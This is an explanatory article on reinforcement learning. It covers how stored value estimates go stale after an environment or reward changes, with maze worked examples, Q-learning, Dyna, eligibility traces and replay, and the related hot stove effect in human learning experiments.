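# Stale cached values after the environment or the reward changes

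## Values, models and exploration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. The agent acts on an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon, Go and video games, and psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. Many agents use a table or a neural network to store estimates of the future reward that follows from each state (the situation the agent is in) or action. These stored estimates are called cached values, and the agent uses them without working out the consequences afresh.

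### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the field's basic terms with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A state is a situation in which the agent, here the robot, has to choose. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. An action is a choice available in a state. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low, it can also go home to recharge. The reward is a single number the agent receives after each action. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low".

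Some tasks break up into episodes, separate runs after each of which the agent starts again, like games of chess or trips through a maze. The robot's job has no natural end, so a plain sum of its rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives. The agent then tries to maximise the return:

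G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Value is easy to confuse with reward, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls.

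The robot example shows how much an action's immediate reward can differ from its value. Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities as letters, so this example assumes values for them. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average, a wait brings in 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that a search has an even chance of running a high battery down to low, and an even chance of draining a low one completely. The best policy is then to search on high and recharge on low, which makes the high state worth about 13.8 and the low state about 12.4. Recharging is the best action on a low battery even though it earns nothing on that step, because it returns the robot to the better state. It is worth 12.4, against 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching.

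### Learning values from experience

That calculation used the probabilities, which an agent usually does not have. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates action values from experience alone, and *SPOTting the Future* (2026) still describes it as the foundation of modern value-based methods. After every step the agent changes one entry in its table:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × (R + γ × max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A))

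S is the state the agent was in, A the action it took, R the reward that followed and S′ the state it reached. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left. The term max Q(S′, a) is the largest stored value among the actions available in S′. R + γ × max Q(S′, a) is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the reward actually received with a stored estimate of the rewards after it. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. At α = 1 the new estimate replaces the old, and at α = 0.1 the stored value moves a tenth of the way toward the new estimate.

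Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step. All stored values start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the value of its last step rises from 0 to 0.1, and every other value stays at 0. If the agent takes the same path on the next run, its second-to-last step leads to a square with a stored value of 0.1, so the value of that step rises to 0.0095. Each further run along this path extends the nonzero values back by one more step.

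Each update also changes only the entry for the state and action that the agent has just experienced. Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step size shrinks suitably. They add that any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in the general case must also keep updating every pair.

Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but its update uses the stored value of the action the agent actually takes in S′ instead of the largest stored value there. Its values therefore describe the policy in use, including its random moves. Sarsa(λ) adds eligibility traces, a fading memory of recent states and actions, so that a single prediction error updates the whole path that led to it, with the most recent steps changing most.

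### Model-free and model-based learners

Model-free learners, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, learn values or actions directly from experience, without predicting what their actions will lead to. Model-based learners learn how states follow one another and what rewards they give, and compute their choices from that.

Sutton and Barto contrast model-free and model-based choice using an imaginary rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right at a first junction and again at a second, then reaches one of four boxes. From left to right, the boxes hold rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. A model-free rat that has run the maze often enough stores six numbers: 4 for turning left at the first junction, 3 for turning right there, and one for each of the four turns that can follow. It goes left, then right, and collects 4. The six numbers don't record which junction a left turn leads to or which box the 4 came from.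 A model-based rat stores a map of the maze and the reward in each box. At the first junction it compares the possible routes and picks the best, which is also left, then right. While the maze and its rewards stay the same, the two rats behave identically.

Value iteration is a standard way to compute values from a model. It starts from any figures at all and then sweeps through the states, replacing each state's value V(s) as follows:

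V(s) ← max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the model's probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over every possible next state and reward. For each action, the update computes the expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, then stores the largest result. The sweeps stop once the values hardly change.

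For the can-collecting robot, starting from zero, the first sweep gives values of 2 for the high-battery state and 1 for the low-battery state, and the second gives 3.35 and 1.9. In these two sweeps, waiting looks like the best action on a low battery. In the third, recharging becomes better because the value of the high-battery state has grown enough to make up for a step without reward. Further sweeps raise the values to 13.8 and 12.4.

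In the Dyna scheme, an agent can also use a model to fill its table of cached values. In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step, makes the ordinary Q-learning update, and records the resulting state and reward in its model. It then repeats the following steps a fixed number of times. It picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the resulting state and reward in the model, and uses them to make another Q-learning update.

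Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in a maze of 47 squares. The agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance with no imagined steps, about five with 5 imagined steps for every real one, and three with 50. The imagined updates spread value estimates back from the goal while the agent is still near the start. But the model here holds only the last outcome the agent observed for each state and action, so imagined updates can't reflect any change since then. The agent still chooses each move by looking up the values stored in its table.

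### Exploration and replay

The simplest way to use a table of stored action values is to act greedily, which means always taking the action with the highest value. But an agent that always does this gets no further evidence about the other actions. The common fix is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise.

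Sutton and Barto compared greedy and ε-greedy learners on 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. Each run lasted 1,000 choices. The greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. A learner with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action, but could never choose it more than 91 per cent of the time because it kept making random choices even when it had nothing left to learn. A learner with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually have outperformed the one with ε = 0.1.

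Exploration can do more harm than wasting a few choices. In one test, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff, and the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 learned the values of the edge path but sometimes fell because of its random moves. Sarsa's value estimates take those moves into account, so it learned a longer path away from the edge and received more reward per episode.

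Real experience is hard to collect, and the plain Q-learning update uses each piece of it once. Experience replay lets the agent use it many times. The agent stores past experience in a replay buffer, where each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. It keeps learning by drawing entries at random and updating its values from them.

Replay became prominent with the deep Q-network, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image, using a neural network instead of a table. In DeepMind's tests on five of those games, replay significantly improved the scores. It also made learning steadier, because successive updates no longer came from nearly identical moments of play. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) depicts the replay buffer as part of the general agent, where it can supply data for learning a policy, a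 value function or a model. Like Dyna, replay reuses past experience, but it learns directly from the stored records instead of through a model.

### Why agents store values at all

A model-based learner can work out its choices when it needs them, but stored values save computation. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and at a million updates a second, a single sweep of value iteration over them would take about three million years. Reading a stored value takes almost no time. Sutton and Barto describe action values as a cache of one-step searches, which lets the agent act by comparing a few numbers, without needing to know what comes next.

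IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used both stored value estimates and fresh simulations to choose its bets. On some squares, a contestant must bet before seeing the clue. Watson's designers trained a neural network on millions of simulated games to estimate the chance of winning from any point in play, and for most of the game Watson used that network to compare bets. Near the end, so little play remained that it could simulate each bet through to the finish many times. This significantly improved its results, because errors in the stored estimates could do serious harm at that stage. Watson had only a few seconds to choose each bet, which was too little time to simulate every one this way.

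Sometimes there is no time to plan. Engin İpek and colleagues designed a memory controller for computer chips that used Sarsa to choose its next command. It had to compare up to twelve commands within ten clock cycles of a 4-gigahertz processor, or 2.5 billionths of a second.

Animals seem to face the same choice. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) argue that the brain has more than one system for choosing actions, which trade off computational simplicity against flexible and efficient use of experience.

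Storing values is simple, but a stored value reflects the environment as it was when the agent last updated it. Results from the memory controller hint at this drawback. İpek's team trained one version on nine programs and then froze its values. A version that kept learning while the programs ran performed 8 per cent better on average.

If the box that held a reward of 4 in the model-free rat's maze holds 1 the next day, or the empty box holds 10, the rat's six stored numbers stay the same. Some of them are now stale values, which were accurate for yesterday's maze but are wrong for today's because no update has reached them. The rat will still use them to choose its first turn.

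## Why a state the agent no longer visits keeps its old value

A wrong stored value is stale only if it was once right, the environment or reward has since changed, and no update to its table entry has reflected the change.

In a small example maze, an agent starts at S and can go left through rooms L1, L2 and L3, or right through R1, R2 and R3. The doors open only forwards, so the agent has a choice only at S. Leaving L3 ends the run and gives a reward of 4, leaving R3 ends it and gives 2, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent uses Q-learning with a step size of 1, so each update completely replaces the old value.

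Once the agent has walked both corridors often enough, its table holds 4 for L3, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for L2 and 3.24 for L1. Going left from S has a value of 2.916. The same calculation gives 1.458 for going right, so the agent correctly goes left.

### Stale values and other errors

Now suppose the reward at the left exit drops from 4 to 1. Going left from S is then worth only 0.729, but the table still holds the stale value of 2.916.

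An agent's stored values can also be wrong in a maze that has never changed. If the left exit had always given a reward of 0 or 8 with equal probability, an agent with a step size of 1 would store 0 or 8 for L3 after every run, when the correct value is 4. This sampling noise can do lasting damage, because an unlucky 0 may make the agent avoid the left corridor permanently (the hot stove effect). Approximation error arises differently. A neural network that uses one set of weights for thousands of rooms may give L3 a value of 3.7 because it can't fit every room at once.

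A stale model is the easiest of these to confuse with a stale value. A model records single steps, such as "leaving L3 gives a reward of 4", while a value sums up the rewards that follow. At S, an agent with a stale model can calculate 2.916 afresh and walk left, just like an agent that looks the number up. A planner that sees the left exit give a reward of 1 corrects its model and can then calculate the new value at S, 0.729, without further experience. A model-free agent that makes the same observation corrects only its entry for L3.

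Nobody can tell these errors apart from the number alone. A value of 2.916 is stale because of its history, so experimenters who want to study staleness have to check that the agent has learned the original values and then make the change themselves. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) do not judge a learner that never got close to the best performance before the change.

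### Bad news moves back one room per run

The agent doesn't know that the left exit has changed, so it goes left again. Here is what its table holds after each run.

| | Left from S | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.916 | 3.24 | 3.6 | 4 |
| After run 1 | 2.916 | 3.24 | 3.6 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 2.916 | 3.24 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 2.916 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

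The agent goes left four more times. On the fifth run it compares 0.729 with 1.458 and turns right.

The agent updates the entry for S on every run, but the update uses the stored value of L1, which is itself out of date for three runs. The new estimate is 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916, the same as the old one, so the gap is zero and the learning rule leaves the entry unchanged. An entry can therefore receive any number of updates and stay stale, which is why the condition specifies that no update has *carried the news*.

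With a step size of 1, the delay depends on the length of the corridor and not on how far the reward falls. Even if the left exit gave a reward of −100, the agent would still walk into it four times. A smaller step size lengthens the delay, because each entry moves only part of the way toward a neighbour's value, which has itself only partly updated. At a step size of 0.1, after the drop from 4 to 1, the agent makes 45 more left runs before its choice at S reverses. During those runs the entries are partly stale, with values between the old and the new.

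All of this relies on the agent walking the whole corridor. Suppose instead that the agent starts every run in L3. It leaves, collects 1 and corrects the entry for L3. Even after a thousand runs, the table will still hold 3.6 for L2, 3.24 for L1 and 2.916 for going left from S, so the agent will go left if it is put back at S.

Wan and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in a grid of squares, with rewards of 4 and 2 at two exits. After their learners had mastered the grid, they reduced the reward of 4 to 1 and let the learners train only in a zone around that exit, which they could not leave without ending the run. They then tested the learners from starting points all over the grid. Sarsa(λ), a model-free learner, still headed for the exit with the reduced reward, although it had received that reward repeatedly.

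### Good news about an avoided route may never arrive

With the left exit back at 4 and the table back to its original values, suppose the reward at the right exit changes from 2 to 10. Going right from S is now worth 7.29, two and a half times as much as going left, but the table still lists 1.458 for going right.

A greedy agent keeps going left, where its values are all correct. It collects the predicted reward of 4, so it finds no error in any entry it updates. The stale values are all on the right, and because they keep the agent from going there, it never corrects them.

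Random exploration helps, but slowly. With epsilon-greedy choice and ε = 0.1, the agent picks at random on one run in ten, and half of those picks are "left", so it goes right about once in 20 runs. The increase in value also moves back only one room per visit. The first visit raises R3 to 10, the second raises R2 to 9, the third raises R1 to 8.1, and the fourth raises the value at S to 7.29. Four visits take 80 runs on average, and more than 100 about a quarter of the time. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would need 26 visits, or about 520 runs.

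The two cases differ much more in lost reward than in the number of visits. When the left exit dropped to 1, the agent made four runs that earned 1 instead of 2, losing 4 in total. When the right exit rose to 10, the exploring agent made about 76 runs that earned 4 instead of 10, losing about 456. The greedy agent loses 6 on every run indefinitely.

The asymmetry depends on whether the agent uses the exit that changed. If the exit it uses gets worse, the agent finds out by continuing to use it. If that exit gets better, the agent collects the extra reward at once and has no reason to change its choice. If the unused exit gets worse, the agent's stale value for it does no harm, since staying away is still correct. If the exit it uses later gets worse too, the agent may try the other one because of that stale value, and it will then discover the change. An improvement at the unused exit has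 no built-in correction, because the stale value is too low and the agent therefore avoids the only experience that could raise it.

Having a model doesn't remove the problem. Dyna-Q, which makes extra updates to its table from recorded outcomes, showed the same asymmetry in two standard maze tests. In one, the short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened elsewhere. Dyna-Q wandered behind the barrier for a while and then found the new path. In the other, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old path stayed open. Dyna-Q with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration never switched to the shortcut. Its model didn't include the shortcut, so extra planning only strengthened its preference for the old path. Designers can add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions the agent hasn't tried lately, but they have to decide in advance how much reward the agent should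 give up to check for changes.

### Stale values that support each other

One-way doors make the effects of a drop in reward look more orderly than they usually are. Suppose the door between L2 and L3 opens both ways, so that an agent in L3 can either leave or step back to L2. The original table then has one more entry, for stepping back from L3. Its value is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, because the agent could walk forward again and collect the 4. The agent never chooses to step back while leaving is worth 4.

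Now the reward at the exit drops to 1. On its first run after the change, the agent exits, collects 1 and corrects its stored value for exiting. On its second run it reaches L3, compares 1 for exiting with 3.24 for stepping back to L2, and steps back. The values of L2 and L3 now depend only on each other, so each round trip multiplies both by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of stepping back falls from 3.24 to 2.62, then 2.13, 1.72, 1.39, 1.13 and finally 0.92. The agent turns back six times before it takes the exit, so the run takes 16 moves instead of four.

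A discount factor closer to 1 makes this much worse. At 0.99, the agent turns round 68 times. With no discounting, the stored values would never fall and the agent would walk between the two rooms forever.

The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. An overestimate therefore survives as long as any available action leads to another overestimate, and in a corridor that opens both ways, each room has a neighbour that can play this part. Underestimates are easier to correct, because one accurate high value in a neighbouring room is enough to raise a room's value at the next update. Two-way doors therefore do little to slow the spread of a reward increase once the agent has found it, but a decrease takes longer to spread because every overestimated alternative has to be lowered first.

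Computer networks can have a similar loop. Each router estimates its distance to every destination from the estimates its neighbours send it. Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia describes how, when a destination drops off the network, two routers can each keep treating the other as having a route, and each raises its estimate a little after every exchange. Engineers call this "counting to infinity". They make the number that stands for infinity as small as they can, so that the count ends sooner.

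In their grid, Wan and colleagues saw behavior similar to the pacing in L2 and L3. One of their learners kept a model of single steps but updated the stored value of only the state it was in. While training near the exit whose reward was now 1, it corrected the values there but left the old values in the rest of the grid. When they tested it from all over the grid, it mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit, so its reward was usually 0. It probably kept turning round at the border of the corrected zone because squares just outside still had high values and squares inside had low ones. Sarsa(λ), which had no model and still walked to the wrong exit, scored better because it at least got the reward of 1, so a partial correction can be worse than none.

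### Eligibility traces correct only the path just taken

Eligibility traces move information about a change faster than one room per run by spreading each correction over the agent's recent steps.

In the one-way maze with λ = 0.9, a step's share of the correction is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for each room further back. When the agent first collects 1 instead of 4, the error is −3. The entry for going left from S, three steps earlier, changes by −3 × 0.81³, or about −1.59, and falls from 2.916 to 1.32. This is below the 1.458 for going right, so the agent turns right on its next run, after one bad run instead of the four it makes without traces.

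Traces can't update states off the path the agent took. If the agent starts its run in L3, the trace contains only L3, and S keeps its value of 2.916. Similarly, if a side door leads into L1 from a second starting point, a run from S corrects the value of S but not that of the side door, though both lead to the same exit. For the raised reward on the right, traces reduce the number of exploratory visits needed from four to one, so an agent with ε = 0.1 needs about 20 runs instead of 80. They don't help a greedy agent, because it never goes right.

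In *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation), Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) measured how much traces help. They used a grid of 25 by 4 squares, again with one reward that fell from 4 to 1 and another fixed at 2. Each learner first trained in a closed-off area near the exit whose reward had fallen, then on the whole grid until it reliably reached the better exit. Their score adds up the training steps on the whole grid, with each stretch weighted by the share of test runs that still failed. Q-learning scored about 39,500 steps and Sarsa(λ) with λ = 0.95 about 14,900. These two learners differ in more than their traces, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of traces. A learner with a model that updated only its current state scored about 1,700. A learner that ran full value iteration on its model at every step scored 0, since it headed for the better exit from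 the start.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The guarantee that Q-learning's values converge to the correct ones may seem to rule out lasting errors of this kind. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, state the conditions. The agent keeps its values in a table. Rewards stay within fixed bounds. The environment is a fixed Markov process, which means that the average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on the date. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. And for each entry, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on satisfy

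Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, updates can move an entry any distance from its initial value. The sum of their squares is finite, so the steps eventually get small enough for noise to average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

A greedy agent in the maze breaks the condition on visits, because it stops going right. The change in reward breaks the assumption of a fixed environment, but the theorem can still apply after a single change, because it allows the table to start with any values. The stale values then count as the starting values for the new environment, and they will converge to the correct ones if nothing changes again and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and shrinking step sizes can make it very long. Suppose the agent has left L3 a hundred times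 for a reward of 4, with the step sizes above, before the reward drops to 1. Its value for L3 is then close to a plain average of the rewards it has collected there. It needs about 200 more visits to bring that average down to 2, the reward on the right, and other entries have to change after L3 does.

The step sizes that guarantee convergence in a fixed environment make values slow to adjust when the environment or the reward changes. A constant step size keeps up with change far better, but the sum of its squares is infinite, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it, and with noisy rewards the values never quite settle.

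The proof also accounts exactly for the four-run delay. Watkins and Dayan picture every step the agent has taken as a card in a deck, with the newest on top. To find the value of going left from S, a player works down from the top to the first card for that move and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for an older one for the same move. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the room it names and continues with only the cards beneath it. The proof shows that the agent's stored value always equals the best expected return in this game.

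With a step size of 1, the coin always lands heads, so the player uses the top card for S, which comes from the latest run. The agent entered L1 after leaving S, so that run's card for L1 was higher in the deck and is already gone. The player has to use the L1 card from the run before, the L2 card from one run earlier, and the L3 card from one run before that. The value of going left from S therefore always reflects the left exit's reward from three runs before the latest one.

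### Replay as an implicit model

A possible remedy is to put the used cards back into the card game, as experience replay does. Watkins and Dayan observe that an agent that did this endlessly would end up with the best actions for the sample of the environment it had recorded. A planner would get the same actions from a model built on the same records.

The agent that starts every run in L3 still has old records in its replay buffer of the steps from S to L1, from L1 to L2 and from L2 to L3. These records are accurate because the corridor hasn't changed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the buffer holds only the latest record of each of the maze's eight moves. After the agent collects its reward of 1, it can replay the step from L2 and store 0.9, then the step from L1 and store 0.81, then the step from S and store 0.729. This changes the agent's choice at S without the agent having to return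 there.

Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, showed that a model-based method and a model-free method with replay can produce the same values at every step when evaluating a given policy. The stored experience then serves as the model. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, also argue that an agent can plan with replay, by which they mean using more computation, without more data, to improve predictions and behaviour. An agent with a large replay buffer is model-free in that it never predicts an outcome, but it can still use new information to update the values of states it no longer visits.

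How quickly the correction reaches S depends on the order of the replays. Three replays are enough if they run backwards from the exit. If the agent replays its records in the order it walked, the first pass corrects only L2, and the correction takes three passes to reach S. If it draws at random from its eight records, it needs 24 draws on average. Pan, Zaheer and colleagues argue in *Organizing Experience* that a learned model gives more control, because the agent can use it to find the states that lead into the one that has just changed and update those next.

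Unlike this one, real buffers usually keep many old records of L3 giving a reward of 4 alongside the new ones. Each time the agent samples an old record, the update pushes the value back up.

Replay can only propagate changes that the agent has already experienced. If the right exit now gives a reward of 10, every record of it in the buffer still has the old reward of 2. Replaying those records a million times gives a value of 1.458 for going right from S, and so does full value iteration on a model built from them.

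## The hot stove effect: lasting underestimates of avoided options

In the two-corridor maze, the agent's value for going right was correct until the reward at the right exit rose. A learner can also keep a value that is too low even if the environment has never changed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's story of a cat that burned itself on a stove lid and from then on avoided even cold ones, as retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023).

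### How bad luck becomes permanent

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, an option's outcomes vary, so a few of them can be misleading. Second, the learner repeats choices that turned out well and drops those that turned out badly. Third, it sees only the outcomes of the options it chooses.

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, illustrates the problem with an example of two people who try the same decent but uneven restaurant. One has an unusually good meal, goes back, and learns over the next few visits that the place is only decent. The other has an unusually bad meal, never returns, and thinks badly of the place for years. Their first impressions were equally wrong, but only the good one led to more visits, which corrected it. Similarly, Sutton and Barto's greedy learner often stopped choosing the best of ten actions after a disappointing start.

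### A worked case with two samples

Suppose an option's payoff is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples it once and gets X₁. If X₁ is negative, the learner drops the option and keeps X₁ as its estimate of the mean. If X₁ is positive, the learner draws again, gets X₂, and uses the average of the two as its estimate.

Half of all learners drop the option. A standard normal draw that happens to be negative averages −√(2/π), or about −0.80, so that is this group's mean estimate, and it never changes. The other half start with a draw that averages +0.80. Their second draw averages 0, because it doesn't depend on the first, so their final estimates average 0.40. The mean over all learners is

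½ × (−0.80) + ½ × 0.40 = −0.20

or, more exactly, −1/(2√(2π)) ≈ −0.1995. The second sample halves the average error of the lucky learners, while the unlucky ones never take a second sample.

Five in eight learners end up with an estimate that is too low. Half of the learners dropped the option, and all of them have negative estimates. Among those who continued, the second draw is negative half the time, and in half of those cases it is larger in size than the first and pulls the average below 0. That adds a quarter of the continuing half, or one learner in eight, and 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

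If every learner had drawn twice regardless of the first result, the mean estimate would have been 0 and only half of the estimates would have been too low.

### Apparent risk aversion and resistance to new practices

The learner now also has an option that always pays 0. It chooses the variable option until that option's average payoff so far falls below 0, then switches permanently to the sure one. The share of learners that have switched is 62.5 per cent after two draws, 82 per cent after ten and 94 per cent after a hundred. Most learners therefore end up choosing a sure thing over a gamble with the same mean, although nothing in their rule penalises risk. The rule only compares averages, and the variable option's average sooner or later falls below 0. An observer who saw only the learners' choices might conclude that they dislike risk.

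More variable options are underestimated more. In the two-sample case, the mean error is −0.20 times the standard deviation, so an option with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 gets a mean estimate of −1.

Denrell and March offer the hot stove effect as an alternative to the usual explanations, character or culture, for why people and organisations seem cautious and resistant to change. They extend it to competitive selection, where successful practices spread and unsuccessful ones die out. A practice that has a bad first year may disappear before anyone learns how good it is on average.

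Whether learners appear to dislike risk depends on the shape of the payoff distribution. Suppose an option pays 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, so that its mean is again 0. Under the two-sample rule, 81 per cent of learners see two payoffs of 1 and overestimate the option's value as 1. They would choose it over a sure 0 and so appear to seek risk. The mean estimate over all learners is still too low, at −0.45, because the 19 per cent who saw a loss have very low estimates.

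Early results also understate how well a new practice would work with experience, because people are often bad at something the first few times they do it. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) showed that even a learner with foresight and an optimal exploration strategy comes to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve.

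Denrell and March also found that the bias is weaker when learning is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memories, because the learner is then less quick to abandon options that went badly. For the same reason, it stays longer with options that really are poor. In the two-sample case, a tolerant learner that drops the option only after a draw below −1 has a mean error of −0.12 instead of −0.20, and drops the option 16 per cent of the time instead of 50. But if the option's true mean is −1, the tolerant learner takes a second sample half the time, compared with 16 per cent for the stricter one.

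### Fewer samples instead of none

Most avoidance is less complete than the cat's avoidance of the stove. An animal that prefers one kind of plant still comes across the other kind while it searches. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when a bad first impression reduces later sampling without ending it.

In his example, payoffs again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above 0 and just one more if they don't. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 because the ten extra samples outweigh the first two, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 because just one sample is added. Over all learners, the mean estimate is −0.14, and 59 per cent of the estimates are too low.

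Denrell proved that the mean estimate falls below the true mean for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. If a lower first average leads to a larger second sample instead, the mean estimate is too high. The bias shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate, so it matters most for options that people try only a few times.

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applies the hot stove effect to first impressions. People tend to seek out those they like, so a bad first impression leads to fewer meetings and lasts longer than a good one. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two people meet often anyway, as colleagues in the same office do. As a result, people can come to think better of those who are nearby or similar to them than of people from other groups, even if everyone weighs their own experience fairly.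 A difference in opinions is therefore not by itself evidence of prejudice, though prejudice could still be a cause.

### Why Bayesian learners are right on average and mostly too low

All the learners so far take plain averages, so they treat one bad draw as seriously as the average of a hundred. Bayesian learners treat a single draw as weak evidence. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the values an option might have, and revise it by the rules of probability as results come in.

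Suppose options' true means are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each option's payoffs vary around its own mean with standard deviation 1. A Bayesian learner who knows this estimates an option's mean as X₁/2 after one draw, because the prior carries as much weight as one observation, and as (X₁ + X₂)/3 after two draws. As before, the learner draws again only if the first estimate is positive.

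Averaged over all options and learners, the final estimate is exactly 0, the same as the average of the true means. But seven in 12 learners finish below 0, with an average estimate of −0.52, while the other five in 12 average +0.73. The low group's estimates stay closer to the prior because most of its learners stopped after one draw. Everyone in the high group drew twice, which allows their estimates to move further from the prior.

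Denrell proved both results for normally distributed payoffs and priors whenever a higher first estimate leads to a larger second sample. In simulations of his rule, under which learners take two samples and then either ten more or one more, 53.4 per cent of Bayesian learners ended with estimates below 0. The share was 57.7 per cent when payoffs had a variance of 5 instead of 1.

"Too low" here means lower than the average option, not lower than the true mean of the option the learner tried. After any set of draws in this example, that true mean is equally likely to be above or below a Bayesian learner's estimate, so exactly half of the learners underestimate their option. The sampling rule makes most learners believe they have a below-average option, although only half of all learners have one.

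The bias is easier to see when many learners try the same option. If the option's true mean is 0, five in eight Bayesian learners end with an estimate below 0, the same proportion as among learners who use plain averages. The Bayesian learners' mean error is smaller, at −0.07, because the prior pulls extreme estimates back towards 0.

### Experiments with and without forgone outcomes

If the effect comes from missing information, it should disappear when learners also see what the rejected option would have given them. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with a computer game called BeanFest. Players see one bean at a time and decide whether to eat it. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles. Good beans add 10 units of energy and bad ones take away 10. No simple rule links a bean's appearance to its value, so players have to learn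 which kinds are good.

In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and learned a bean's value only if they ate it. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They correctly classified 77 per cent of the bad beans they had seen, but only 61 per cent of the good ones (guessing would give 50 per cent). During the game they ate fewer and fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate stayed about the same, so they were learning not to eat bad beans without correcting their mistaken avoidance of good ones.

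People might also pay more attention to losses. The second experiment, with 208 students in the analysis, separated the two explanations. Half of the students learned a bean's effect only when they accepted it. The other half also saw what a rejected bean would have done. If losses attracted more attention, both groups should have learned the bad beans better than the good ones, but only the group with partial feedback did. Overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups. It made no difference whether the instructions described the game as winning points or avoiding losses.

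Each bean always had the same effect, so unlucky draws can't explain these results. The errors must have had another source, such as confusing a good bean with a bad one that looked similar. This suggests that the hot stove effect doesn't require variable outcomes. Any mistake can last if it makes the learner avoid the experience that would correct it.

Full feedback didn't remove all pessimism, since students in both groups also tended to classify new beans as bad. Fazio and colleagues attribute this to a separate bias, in which people give more weight to resemblance to something bad than to resemblance to something good.

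In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) recruited 525 people online, who each chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 250 points and the other paid either 500 or 0. In one version of the task, the risky button's two payoffs were equally likely throughout, so the two buttons were equally good on average. People who saw only the outcome of their own choice picked the risky button 38 per cent of the time, while those who saw both outcomes picked it 44 per cent of the time. The difference is in the direction that the hot stove effect predicts, but people leaned towards the safe button even with full information, so missing feedback explains at most part of that preference.

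### What can correct the estimate

BeanFest's full feedback was accurate and covered every bean, but information from other people is rarely that good. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes how learning from others can have the opposite effect to the hot stove effect, leading people to take too many risks. People tend to copy those who did well, and the biggest successes come from risky choices, so they hear too little about the risky choices that failed.

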